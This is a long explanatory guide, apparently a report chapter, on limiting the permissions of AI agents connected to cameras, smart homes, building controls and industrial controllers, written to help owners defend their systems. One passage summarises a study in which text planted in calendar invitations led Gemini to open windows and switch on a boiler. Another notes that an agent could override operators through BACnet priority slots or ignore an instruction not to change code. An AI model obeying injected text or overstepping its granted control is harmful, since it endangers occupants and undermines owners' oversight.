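The two camera figures are compatible, because the account could reach 150,000 cameras and the intruder opened at most 4,530. The first figure matters more for setting permissions, since only the intruder's time and interest limited the second. The sources conflict about passwords. The complaint lists password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, among the stolen data, but Verkada found no evidence that anyone had reached the store where it keeps them.

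Verkada and one of its customers, the internet company Cloudflare, both learned of the intrusion from the press. *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (Graham-Cumming, 2021) puts the first unauthorised access to Cloudflare's cameras, which were in five offices, at 14:51 UTC on 8 March. Cloudflare's network monitoring captured the cameras' unusual connections, which later helped it reconstruct events, but the company learned of the intrusion only when a reporter contacted it at 17:50 the next day, 27 hours after the first access. Verkada heard at about 18:00 and cut off the intruder within two hours.

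The intruder also downloaded recordings of Cloudflare's San Francisco lobby from July 2020. Cloudflare normally kept video for 30 days but had saved these for a theft investigation. Saved footage is often the most sensitive, so an agent with access to ordinary recordings shouldn't automatically get access to the archive.

After an earlier break-in in December 2020, a security firm advised Verkada to stop sharing accounts, change its credentials and improve detection. In February 2021, weeks before the intruder gained access, a second firm reported serious gaps in Verkada's account monitoring and administrator privileges.

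Employees also had broad access. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2021), three former employees said more than 100 staff could look through customers' cameras, and two of them said this group included sales staff and interns. With so many people legitimately using powerful accounts, one more login would not have looked unusual.

The FTC made a similar complaint about Ring in a case announced in 2023, alleging that the company had let employees and contractors view customers' private videos whether or not their work required it. One employee used access they already had to watch thousands of recordings of female customers over several months, from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

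Verkada settled its case in 2024. The proposed order announced by the FTC required the company to set up a security programme with outside audits and pay $2.95 million. The payment was for marketing emails that broke the rules on unsubscribing, so the company was not fined for the camera breach. According to the complaint, any one of several "relatively low-cost" measures, including least privilege, would have prevented the breach or reduced its impact. This claim was never tested at trial, but it is plausible for least privilege, because an account limited to one customer's open support request would have exposed only that customer's cameras.

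Neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent using that support account would have had access to the same 150,000 cameras. Anyone who could inject instructions into a support request might have been able to control the agent.

### The case for broad access

Verkada's support team had a sensible reason for wanting access to everything. Customers want a failed camera fixed the same day, and support staff can't predict whose will fail next. Agents can need broad access too. A guard looking for a lost child in a shopping centre needs every camera immediately, and an agent that stops for approval at each one would be too slow to help. Owners also can't foresee every question they will want to ask an agent. Narrow permissions take staff time to create and maintain, and Verkada's guide recommends reusing one key for different applications "as much as possible". Verkada allows each organisation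 only ten keys.

Emergencies are the best argument for broad access, but they justify it only while they last. The shopping centre could prepare a second credential that covers all the cameras and lasts an hour, for the guard to switch on when a child goes missing. Switching it on adds a few seconds' delay, and the centre should practise it. The credential itself has to expire. Verkada's programs use tokens that last 30 minutes, but a program that still holds the underlying key can request another.

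Support work doesn't need permanent access either. Verkada's current list of permissions includes one to "enable support access to organization", so a customer's administrator can control whether support staff get in. A customer that needs help at 3 am may have to wake the administrator, but that is a modest inconvenience for a psychiatric hospital.

An owner can measure how often unforeseen questions come up. Suppose the warehouse records every request to its agent for a month, along with the cameras and hours each one needed. If 95 of 100 requests needed one day of footage from one camera, permanent access to everything would help with only the other five. Some of those five may not need images. To answer "Which part of the site was busiest?", the agent needs only a count of people or vehicles from each camera, so the warehouse could grant access to counts from all 60 cameras while restricting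 the images.

A shared key needs every permission that any of its applications needs, so a program that counts visitors may also get access to number plates. Sharing also saves less work than it seems to, because Verkada doesn't allow changes to a key's permissions after creation. When one application needs a new permission, all the applications sharing its key need a new key. Cancelling a shared key because one agent misbehaves also disconnects the rest. Verkada once required customers to use a single key that never expired. When it replaced this system, it said the old key was simple to set up but became hard to manage as connections multiplied. With only ten keys, a large customer can give each agent that sees footage its own key and let lower-risk programs share the others.

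Broad access is easiest to defend in a home with two cameras that both face the driveway. Limiting an assistant to one of them would protect almost nothing, so the owner can reasonably let it view both. The owner should still not let it control the cameras, because an assistant that only answers questions about deliveries doesn't need to be able to disable them.

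## Setting permissions for homes and buildings

People connect an assistant to their heating, lights or locks mostly to let it control them, so the owner has to decide how much write access to give. The owner can limit access by device (the living-room thermostat but not the boiler), by function (locking the front door but not unlocking it) or by value (setting the thermostat only between 17 and 22 °C). Home products usually offer some choice over which devices the assistant can control, and several treat unlocking or disarming separately, but owners generally have to set up limits on values themselves.

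The same choices apply to office lifts. A single "lift control" permission would be too broad if it covered both calling a lift and taking it out of service. Calling a lift has the same effect as pressing the button, but taking it out of service could strand a wheelchair user on the sixth floor.

### Home Assistant's exposed devices and its MCP server

Home Assistant is free software that people run at home to control devices from many manufacturers. Its voice assistant, Assist, can access only the "entities" (individual sensors, controls or functions) that the owner exposes to it. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this limit stops people from accidentally operating locks and garage doors by voice. The owner can expose different entities to Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa.

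Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says that nothing is exposed to the voice assistant until the owner chooses it. However, Linwood reported in a post on the software's user forum, *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, that the defaults had exposed one door lock and not another. This is one user's experience, but owners can check the list of exposed devices in only a minute.

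When Home Assistant (2024) first let language models control devices, its built-in interface gave them access to the same exposed entities as Assist. The current MCP server, which connects outside apps such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives much broader access by default. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" covers only the exposed entities. The other set, called "Home Assistant", can read every entity, log and history and "perform any action". In a new installation, the server's main address offers both sets and requires an administrator's login. An owner who has hidden the front-door lock from Assist therefore gives ChatGPT access to it by connecting with the default settings.

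Installations that predate this default keep their earlier selection, so two homes with the same software can have different permissions. The default also includes any tools the owner adds later. For example, if the owner adds support for KNX, a control standard used in homes and commercial buildings, a connected app can use the KNX tools that come with it without the owner approving them.

To limit the app's access, the owner can turn off "Expose all AI tools" and select only "Device control", or give the app the separate address for that set of tools. Creating a non-administrator account for the app also helps, because under the default settings such an account can't use any other address.

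The main address has a read-only option, which is off by default. It removes the tools that change things, but an app with both sets of tools can still read the history of every sensor, which shows when the house is usually empty. For an app that uses "Device control", the server provides a plain-text snapshot of the exposed entities, so the owner can check what the app sees.

The broad default is useful for troubleshooting. Someone who asks an AI app why the hall light didn't come on last night needs it to read logs and perhaps reload a faulty connection, which "Device control" doesn't allow. A community-built server called ha-mcp, listed in the Glama directory, can also create automations and manage backups. Those automations are standing rules that can remain after the server is removed, so an owner who connects a repair tool for an afternoon should note what it creates before removing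 it.

General-purpose assistants can already operate a home. Home Assistant gives set-up steps for ChatGPT, Claude, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Claude connects from the cloud even when the user runs the desktop app, so the owner has to make Home Assistant accessible from the internet. Claude asks before it uses a tool unless the user chooses to always allow it. Most people will probably choose that quite soon for lights, which is a good reason to leave the lock off the list of devices the assistant can control.

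### What Gemini can reach

Google announced a replacement for Google Assistant on its speakers and displays in *Gemini for Home*. The Gemini phone app has a separate connection to Google Home. According to Google's list of what that connection allows, the app can control the same homes and devices as the user's account, including any that are later added by the user or shared by somebody else. It can also see information about devices that other members of the household use.

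That permission can grow considerably without anyone reviewing it. If a user connects Gemini to a home with four lamps and installs motorised shutters a year later, Gemini can open the shutters.

Google limits some functions in Gemini's phone app, which can't complete security actions that require a PIN, such as unlocking a door. It opens the Google Home app instead, where the user can complete the action. This restriction came with Gemini. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a post on Google's forum, ElPell asked why Gemini on a watch wouldn't open a garage door. A community specialist suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still supported such actions.

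Google warns people not to rely on Gemini where a device's failure to start or stop could cause injury. This matters most for plugs and switches, which Gemini can turn on and off just as it can with lights. A smart plug might run a lamp, an electric heater or a fish tank's pump, but it is categorized as an "outlet" in every case. For the heater, an ordinary socket is the safest choice.

### Why unlocking needs a stronger check than locking

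An assistant can usually do more harm by wrongly unlocking the front door than by wrongly locking it. Someone locked out may have to find a key, but a door unlocked at 2 am can let a stranger in, and locking it again doesn't make them leave. Likewise, wrongly disarming a burglar alarm is usually worse than wrongly arming it. But locking a small child out in winter is dangerous, and paramedics may need a door opened quickly. A lock that always opens by hand from the inside, whatever an assistant has ordered, can solve part of the problem.

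Alexa can't unlock doors until the user enables the feature in the Alexa app. When the feature was new, Consumer Reports found that enabling it required the user's Amazon password and a new PIN, which the user then had to speak each time they unlocked a door. Anyone in the room can hear a spoken PIN, so the lock maker Schlage (2023) advises changing it regularly.

Amazon requires users to opt in to disarming an alarm by voice and to set up a code. If the user creates a new code, Alexa checks it and then sends the alarm company an order to disarm, without the code. If the user keeps an existing alarm PIN, the alarm company's own system has to check it. Using the existing PIN is stronger, because a mistaken order from Alexa still fails without the right PIN.

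Amazon doesn't mention a code for arming an alarm, though arming can also weaken protection. If a window is open, Alexa can offer to bypass its sensor and arm the system anyway. The only bypass option covers every sensor that needs bypassing, so the user can't choose just some of them. Amazon does require an alarm set to "away" to be disarmed before it can switch to "night", a mode for when people are asleep inside. Without this rule, somebody could use an "arm" command, with no code, to switch an empty house to the less protective mode.

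Other companies set different limits. The security company Alarm.com groups unlocking a door, opening a garage and disarming the alarm, according to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*. Alexa can use these commands only if the user enables the group, sets a four-digit PIN and already has permission on their own account. SimpliSafe lets Alexa and Google Assistant arm the system and lock the door, but not unlock it, according to *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant to communicate*.

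| Connection | Can the assistant unlock a door? | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Home Assistant, exposed devices only | Only if the lock is on the list | Owner |
| Home Assistant, default MCP connection | Yes | Owner |
| Gemini phone app | No, it hands over to the Google Home app | Google |
| Alexa | Only after the user enables it | Owner |
| Alarm.com through Alexa | Only with secure commands enabled and a PIN | Owner |
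| SimpliSafe through Alexa or Google Assistant | No | SimpliSafe |

Routines, which are standing rules that carry out several actions together, complicate these checks. Schlage confirms that an Alexa routine can include unlocking, so anyone who sets one up should test whether it requires the PIN when it runs. This matters more with Alexa+, Amazon's newer generative AI assistant, because users can create routines entirely by voice.

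Alexa+ also chooses more of the actions itself. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* gives an example in which a user says "It's dark in this room" and the assistant adjusts the lights. An update covered in T3's *Alexa+ just got a major free update* extended such requests to more brands, including the lock maker Yale, with Alexa+ working out which device to use. Unless users limit a request to one device by naming it, such as "the hall lamp", they rely on whatever limits the owner set earlier.

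Upgrading to Alexa+ can also remove a lock-screen restriction. Alexa has a setting that stops earbuds and smart glasses from answering personal requests, including those about smart-home devices, while the owner's phone is locked. Amazon's *Set Up Lock Screen Security with Alexa* says the setting isn't available with Alexa+. Owners who relied on it should check their permissions again after upgrading.

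### The SmartThings study of 2016

Well before language models could operate a lock, researchers had measured how often home apps receive too much access. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, which then had more apps than any competitor. The study analysed the code of 499 of the platform's 521 apps and compared what each app could do with what it used.

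More than 55% of the apps had access to commands or readings they didn't use. About 42% received whole capabilities they had neither requested nor used. The two groups overlap, so the figures can't be added.

The researchers traced this to two decisions in the platform's design. First, SmartThings bundled commands into capabilities, and the "lock" capability included both locking and unlocking. An app designed only to lock the door automatically could therefore also unlock it. Second, SmartThings granted access by device. If a user let an app check the battery in a door lock, the app could also open the lock and set its entry codes. Even a careful developer could not avoid this extra access, and the installation screen listed compatible devices without showing which capabilities the app requested.

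Sixty-eight of the apps were already providing extra features through access they hadn't requested. Any platform that tightens its permissions late will break some harmless apps.

The researchers also surveyed 22 SmartThings users about a battery-monitoring app. Twenty wanted it to monitor their door lock, but only three realised that it could send the door codes to somebody else. The sample was small, and the users were enthusiasts who probably understood the system better than most owners. The team's tests showed that the design flaws could let an attacker add a door code or set off a false fire alarm.

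SmartThings described the vulnerabilities as hypothetical and said its app approval process protected customers. It had made some updates before the study came out. It later replaced the whole app system and set 31 December 2022 as the shutdown date for the old one.

Today's apps request scopes instead. SmartThings' *API Access App Setup* lists separate scopes for reading a device, operating it, and renaming or deleting it, and each can apply to one device or to all of them. A battery monitor can be allowed to read the lock but not open it, which solves much of the second problem. The first remains, because no listed scope separates locking from unlocking. Apps can get a scope to read whether a burglar alarm is armed, but no listed scope lets them arm or disarm it. Another scope lets an app write standing rules, and owners should grant it sparingly.

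SmartThings has also shortened the life of personal access tokens, which developers use for testing. SmartThings' *Changes To Personal Access Tokens (PAT)* says the old ones had very wide permissions and were "basically anonymous". New tokens last 24 hours, but SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions* says those created before 30 December 2024 may last up to 50 years. Anyone who experimented with SmartThings before then should check for old tokens and delete them.

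Splitting permissions further would give users more to configure. Fernandes and colleagues compared Apple's HomeKit, which at the time let an app into the whole home or none of it, with AllJoyn, which allowed separate rules for each function of a device. AllJoyn's approach was more precise, but ordinary users had to write the rules when they installed an app. The researchers proposed grouping commands by risk. Alarm.com's "secure commands" do roughly this, adding one question about doors and alarms that most people can answer.

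### What a calendar invitation could do to a home

An assistant based on a language model is open to prompt injection, unlike the apps in the SmartThings study, which ran fixed code. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested how much control this could give an outsider, using their own accounts with Gemini's web app, its phone app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They put the hostile text in a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document. The user then asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

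The researchers demonstrated 14 harmful outcomes. In the three that involved home equipment, Gemini opened the windows in a flat, switched on the boiler and turned the lights on or off. The attacker needed no special equipment, only the user's email address.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks by adapting a standard for car cybersecurity. They scored each outcome for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm and kept the worst of the four. They then combined that score with a likelihood score, the average of six measures such as the expertise and time an attacker would need. They rated opening the windows as "critical", and the boiler and lights as "high".

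The window's rating depends partly on a debatable choice. The researchers scored its safety impact as "severe", because a burglar could climb in, and its privacy impact as "critical". On safety alone, their method would have rated it "very high". They gave the boiler and the lights the same safety score, although switching off the lights while somebody is on the stairs could be much worse than heating a tank of water. Owners can use the method but should redo the scores for their own homes.

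The headline result, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, is also slightly off. The study's list puts ten of the 14 threats in that range, or 71%. The researchers showed one outcome in two versions, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. That June, Google said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and better detection of hostile instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 working. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of defences would reduce the risk to "medium" for the windows and "low" for the boiler and lights. They based these ratings on a new estimate of how hard an attack would be, and did not repeat the attacks against Google's new protections.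 They left the potential harm unchanged, which is why the windows still rank above the lights.

The study gives owners a good reason to limit which devices an assistant can control, as well as which functions it can use. An assistant that is banned from unlocking doors might still be able to open a motorised window on the ground floor. Any opening that a person could climb through should get the same protection as the front door. The study also recommends a button that reverses the assistant's last action. This works well for lights, but it helps with a window only if somebody is home to notice.

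Limits on values would help with the boiler and the heating. In Home Assistant, the owner can write a short script that accepts only temperatures from 17 to 22 °C and expose the script to Assist without exposing the thermostat. Someone could then trick an assistant that uses "Device control" into making the house slightly too warm, but the assistant couldn't turn the heating up to 30 °C or off in a frost.

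### Priorities in commercial buildings

In a large building, several people and systems may send commands to the same fan. Many commercial systems handle this through BACnet, an open standard for building equipment. A BACnet controller keeps 16 numbered slots for commands to each output and carries out the command in the lowest-numbered filled slot. The standard reserves slots 1 and 2 for life safety and slot 8 for a human operator. If an agent always writes to slot 12, a fire system or a member of staff can override it at any time.

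However, the agent's command stays in slot 12 until something clears it. Suppose an agent slows a fan on Friday, an operator manually speeds it up on Saturday, and the operator clears that manual command on Monday. The fan slows down again, even if the agent lost its access on Sunday. Whoever removes an agent from a building therefore has to clear its slots.

The slot numbers also don't prove who sent a command. Unless the controller or a gateway prevents it, an agent could write to slot 1 and override the operator. The software between the agent and the building should therefore set the slot number itself and not accept one from the agent.

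### Google's data-centre cooling system

By 2018, Google had given an AI system limited write access to large cooling equipment. In 2016, its AI company DeepMind had built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling, which staff applied by hand. Operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. DeepMind described the resulting system in a 2018 article, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

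Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it could only predict with low confidence. The system then sent the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before applying them.

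The local check in DeepMind's cooling system is the most useful part of the design for anyone connecting an agent today. Operators defined the limits and the local system enforced them on site, so a fault in the cloud could not push the cooling outside its permitted range. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary rules. DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability.

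The savings were still large. DeepMind reported that they grew from about 12% when autonomous control began to around 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data. These are the company's own figures, measured against the sites' earlier performance. They also come from data centres, which have unusually good sensors and engineers on hand, so the owner of an office block shouldn't expect the same savings.

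Later tests in other buildings produced smaller savings. Google and DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, to control the cooling at two commercial facilities. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% at one and 13% at the other. Jim Gao, who had worked on the data-centre project, co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for industrial cooling.

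These systems receive sensor readings and numerical targets, not the emails and calendar invitations that can mislead home assistants. A building could also have an assistant people can talk to, with a controller of this kind underneath it. The assistant would pass on a request for a cooler meeting room, and the controller would decide which valves and fans to adjust, within limits the assistant can't change.

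## Setting permissions for industrial control networks

An agent on an industrial control network can have four kinds of access: reading plant data, drafting code for a controller, loading code into the controller, and changing live values such as setpoints. Vendors sometimes put two or more of these under a single setting, so the owner has to check which ones a product includes.

Suppose a dairy pasteurises milk by heating it to at least 72 °C for 15 seconds. An agent with read access can report that the heater has used more steam since Tuesday. An agent that drafts code can write a new start-up sequence, but the sequence has no effect on the milk until somebody loads it into the PLC. After that, it controls every start. An agent that can change live values can lower the heater's setpoint immediately, while the existing program keeps running.

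Loading code needs the strictest control of the four. The program determines how the controller responds to every reading, and it often contains the limits that would reject a bad setpoint. Errors in code are also harder to notice than a wrong setpoint, which appears on the operator's screen, because they may have no effect until a rare condition occurs months later.

### Reading plant data and changing live values

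WinCC OA is supervisory software from ETM professional control, a Siemens subsidiary. Its MCP server connects AI assistants to a running plant. WinCC OA's instructions include the sample requests "Show me all temperature values in the plant", which needs only read access, and "Set the setpoint for pump P-101 to 50%", which needs write access.

The owner chooses between them by listing the permitted tools in a configuration file. The instructions list 20 tools to exclude if the owner wants to prevent writes, but their first example of a read-only list includes one of these. That tool is for connections that use OPC UA, an open standard for exchanging industrial data. A second list, labelled a "safe starting point", omits the tool and is the better one to copy.

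Owners of older installations should check their lists too. In ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server*, the sample file for version 1.3.1 had the list that allows live writes switched on and the read-only list switched off. The current sample has both switched on, one after the other. Whoever installs the server should delete the live-write list rather than rely on the program to use the read-only one.

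Some of the 20 tools can do more damage than a wrong setpoint would. Two change or delete alarm settings, and another two change or delete the minimum and maximum of a value. An agent with these tools could widen a limit and then write a value that the old limit would have blocked. If an agent can change a value, somebody else should control that value's limits and alarms.

The list selects tools by type, so an agent given the write tool to adjust one pump may be able to write to the others. The server also accepts custom tools, so an engineer could replace the general write tool with one that adjusts only pump P-101.

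The American company Inductive Automation (2025) announced an MCP module for Ignition, its supervisory platform, in September 2025. The early-access version has no built-in tools. According to the company's *MCP Module Early Access*, the owner writes a script for each tool the agent will have. The dairy could write a tool that raises the heater's setpoint by half a degree and never create a general "write value" tool.

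This takes work, and one early user called the empty module "unsatisfying out the gate" before building a set of tools. Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server* is a ready-made alternative, a community connector that can read from and write to a live Ignition system. It saves the scripting, but the owner has to remove access instead of adding it.

Even with hand-written tools, an asterisk in Ignition's configuration can undo the restriction. The owner can list the tools that a server offers or enter an asterisk to offer every tool in the project. Inductive Automation's set-up example uses the asterisk and describes it as useful for testing. If it stays in place after testing, any tool later added to the project will be available to the agent without anyone's approval.

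Inductive Automation provides no support for the early-access version of the module, which is a good reason to keep it off a production line. Most early users may not need it there, because agents can do development work on a test system that isn't connected to physical equipment. In the company's survey of people who downloaded the module, about 80% wanted agents to help develop projects, for example by writing scripts and building screens.

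### Drafting controller code

Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers, includes an AI assistant in FactoryTalk Design Studio, its software for programming them. Rockwell's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot* lists requests to create a program, change a routine, assign a program to a controller within the project, and undo the last change. The assistant can explain safety-related code and device settings but cannot modify them.

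Bacidore reported in *Let generative AI be your design Copilot* that users can also ask the assistant for live controller states and values from the running plant, and that it highlights its code changes for approval.

A setting called Project Access controls whether the assistant can reach a project. Rockwell Automation's *Enable FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot* describes the setting as covering both reading and writing, so an engineer who only wants an explanation of old code must also allow changes. Rockwell now turns the setting on by default, though an older copy of its page gave the default as off. Rockwell's *Enable Project Access* explains that the setting applies to one user and one project, so if one engineer turns it off, a colleague's assistant can still open the same project.

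In April 2026, Siemens launched a more independent product that carries out multi-step tasks inside TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* lists writing and testing controller code, making bulk changes, setting motor drive parameters and configuring networks. According to Siemens, the agent checks its own output and repeats the work until the output is ready for an engineer to review.

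The review matters because, as Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent* notes, Siemens doesn't guarantee that the generated code is correct. Antomatix, an automation blog, built a test project with a conveyor that should run when the start signal is on and the stop signal is off:

`Run := Start AND NOT Stop`

The blogger deliberately left out "NOT", so the conveyor would run only when both signals were on. A reviewer could easily overlook the missing word among hundreds of blocks of code. The blogger then asked Eigen to find the fault and added "Do not change anything yet." Giving Eigen a copy of the project would protect the original even if Eigen ignored that instruction.

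Simulation can catch some of these mistakes. Schneider Electric, a French maker of industrial equipment, has an assistant that mainly supports engineering and writing code, according to Automation World's *Inside Schneider Electric's New Industrial Copilot with Aurelien LeSant*. *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI* (Payne, 2026) reports that the company's agents test control logic in simulation before it goes to real hardware. Such a test would reveal the conveyor fault as soon as the simulated conveyor was started, but it would miss a valve that sticks in cold weather unless somebody had included that problem in the simulation.

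| Product | Read live data | Draft controller code | Load code | Change live values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinCC OA's MCP server | Yes | – | – | If the owner lists the write tools |
| Ignition's MCP module | If the owner writes a tool | – | – | If the owner writes a tool |
| Rockwell's Copilot | Yes | Yes, except safety code | – | – |
| Siemens' Eigen | – | Yes | – | – |

A dash means that the vendor's description doesn't include the function. It doesn't mean that the product blocks it, and the owner should ask.

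Siemens claims that Eigen works two to five times faster than people, and Payne cites a reduction of up to 50% in engineering time for Schneider's assistant. These are company figures, but even a smaller gain would put pressure on reviewers. If a change once took ten hours to write and two to check, and the writing now takes two, checking goes from a sixth of the work to half of it, so a manager looking for further savings will look there next.

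### Loading code and the key switch

Engineers have traditionally loaded code as a separate step, from a computer connected to the plant. That separation is weakening. Bacidore described an upcoming Rockwell release that would let users go "directly from cloud to controller".

*TiaCommander*, a third-party MCP server for Siemens' TIA Portal, also advertises deployment, along with programming and hardware configuration. Its 16 tools cover 166 actions, so a gateway that checks only the tool's name could allow a harmless action and a dangerous one under the same rule. The gateway needs to check the action as well. TiaCommander also stores controller passwords, and it tries the project's own password first, then a global one. If the global password opens every controller, separate project passwords add little protection, and the owner would do better to leave the global password unset.

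In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used malware that became known as Triton to try to reprogram the controllers of the plant's safety system. The attempt caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down.

The intruders reached the safety controllers over the plant's network. Safety systems should therefore be on a separate network, with no route from any computer that an agent uses. Rockwell's ban on changing safety code follows the same principle but restricts only Rockwell's own assistant, whereas removing the route blocks any agent or intruder trying to connect from those computers.

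The safety controllers also had a physical key switch, which somebody had left in the position that allows new programs to be loaded. With the key in the "run" position, the controllers would have rejected the new code. Software can't turn the key, so this is one of the few permissions an agent can't acquire by mistake or through a stolen password.

Using the switch properly takes time because an engineer has to walk to the cabinet for each update. At an unstaffed pumping station, that could mean a two-hour drive, which probably explains why people leave the key in the position that allows updates. On many controllers, the "run" position blocks new programs but still accepts new setpoints. The dairy could therefore let an agent adjust the heater while the key prevents the agent from changing the program.

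### The joint guidance of December 2025

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most complete official advice on these choices. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies want owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. For example, an ordinary alarm on the dairy's steam meter might reveal the leaking heater without AI. In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) advises using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

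CISA says that language models are "typically" used at the business levels of the Purdue model, but that statement doesn't forbid using them lower down. Vendors are already moving language models closer to the machinery. ManufacturingTomorrow's *ROCKWELL AUTOMATION TO ADVANCE INDUSTRIAL INTELLIGENCE THROUGH EDGE-BASED GENERATIVE AI* (2025) describes a small language model that Rockwell built with the chip company NVIDIA. The model is designed to run on operator panels, which belong at level 2, and at sites with no outside connection.

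A local model lets plant data stay on site and keeps working when the internet connection fails. The agencies tell owners to ask vendors whether a product can run locally. But this setup also puts a language model on the screen that operators use to control the process, so the owner should find out whether the model can operate the controls or only read the display.

CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false answers. It also notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers.

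For safety, milk at the dairy has to be hot enough for long enough. A conventional control sends underheated milk back through the heater, and it has to respond the same way to the same readings every time. The agent should have no access to the valve that diverts the milk, to the temperature limit or to the sensor's calibration.

For other decisions, the agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". They are concerned about safety and about AI systems responding too slowly for the process, and they warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend defining in advance when a person must step in, based on safety thresholds, a second sensor or a change in the state of the plant. The dairy's agent might have to stop and ask when two thermometers disagree by more than a degree, or when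 the line switches from cleaning to production.

The guidance to "limit" an agent's control leaves the owner a lot of discretion, because it doesn't specify how much control is too much, or for which processes. NSA asks for a person in "critical decisions", but someone still has to decide which decisions are critical. Ranking the agent's actions by impact and reversibility is a reasonable way to do that.

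The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to switch. Testing should start away from the live plant. Later tests can connect a real controller to a simulated process, and the system should go into production for further testing only after that. In contracts, owners should ask for the power to turn off AI features and for a warning if the vendor learns that its AI can give improper advice.

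CISA and its partner agencies acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly address office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that plants require. They also consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

AI-enabled attacks on operational technology are expected to increase as organisations deploy more AI, and connections exposed to the internet are a particular concern. Before connecting an agent, an owner should make sure no controller is reachable from the public internet, where attackers can search for it.

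### Exported data

Several designs follow the agencies' preference for moving data out of the plant. In the least exposed one, the dairy copies the previous day's readings to a file each night, and an agent with no connection to the plant analyses the file in the office.

Day-old data is good enough for many purposes. In a fictional example from CISA, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, so a one-night delay would hardly matter. Nodeblue's separate connector for Rockwell controllers works on exported project files, so an agent can also explain a program without accessing the controller that runs it.

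This design costs little, but somebody has to maintain the export, and the agent can't help when a pump fails at 3 am. The design also doesn't protect data after export, including project files that contain the plant's control logic. It doesn't prevent bad recommendations either. If the agent wrongly reports that the heater is fine and the dairy cancels the inspection, the heater may fail even though the agent never had access to it.

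### One-way and brokered links

A live link sends current readings from the plant to the agent without giving the agent standing access to the plant's network. The two common ways to build this link offer different levels of protection.

A data diode enforces one-way traffic in hardware. In a typical design, the plant side has a light transmitter and the office side has only a receiver, so no command can travel back, whatever the software does. But the receiver also can't confirm that a reading arrived or ask for a missing one, so the sender may have to repeat data. Engineers can't use the link for remote repairs.

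A brokered link puts a server, the broker, between the two networks. The plant sends readings to the broker, and the agent collects them there. This is cheaper, and it is more flexible because the broker can check who is requesting data and confirm deliveries. But the broker is software, so a configuration mistake or a break-in could open a path into the plant. CISA recommends one-way transfer where data has to reach business networks, along with staging areas that staff can audit.

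The dairy can also send less data. The agencies suggest moving only the features or summaries that the AI system needs. A thermometer that reports every second produces 86,400 readings a day, and one-minute averages would reduce that to 1,440. The averages are enough to show that the heater is using more steam, and they reveal less about how the dairy runs its process. But they would hide a two-second drop in temperature, so the plant's own alarms must still receive the full readings.

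Neither kind of link can correct a faulty sensor or stop an operator from acting on bad advice. They also cover only the traffic that passes through them. If an engineer's laptop has an AI assistant and an open session on the plant network, the assistant can bypass the diode.

### Suggestions that an operator enters

The next step is to let the agent advise the operator. The dairy's agent might recommend lowering the heater from 78 to 76 °C. The operator decides whether to enter the new value, so the agent needs no write access.

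Siemens sells assistants of this kind. According to Drives and Controls, its Operations Copilot lets shop-floor workers ask questions about machine data and get help with errors. *Siemens Insights Hub Production Copilot at SPS 2025* describes a related product that lets customers choose what data each agent can read and which actions it can trigger. The setting for actions deserves attention because a product bought for advice may later be able to trigger actions too.

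The main drawback of this design is the time it takes the operator. Google's cooling system chose new settings every five minutes. An operator entering them by hand would make 96 changes in an eight-hour shift, which would take more than an hour and a half at one minute each. The design suits processes that need a few adjustments a day.

Operator review of an AI agent's suggestions depends on the operator checking each one. CISA recommends training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. An operator who can hear a pump rattling has information the agent may lack. CISA also suggests putting the agent's suggestions through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

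False alarms make checking harder. Suppose the heater develops a fault on one day in 100. The agent detects 95% of the faults but also raises an alarm on 5% of the normal days. Over 1,000 days, it would raise about 59 alarms, and only nine or ten of them would be real. The dairy's operators would soon learn to ignore the agent, even though it is 95% accurate. For this reason, the agencies tell owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

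The opposite problem occurs when the agent is nearly always right. Operators get used to accepting its suggestions, and over the years they may forget how to run the process without it.

### Direct writes within limits

In the most exposed of these designs, the agent changes live values itself. The dairy might let it set the heater to between 74 and 78 °C, in half-degree steps, and the PLC would reject any other value.

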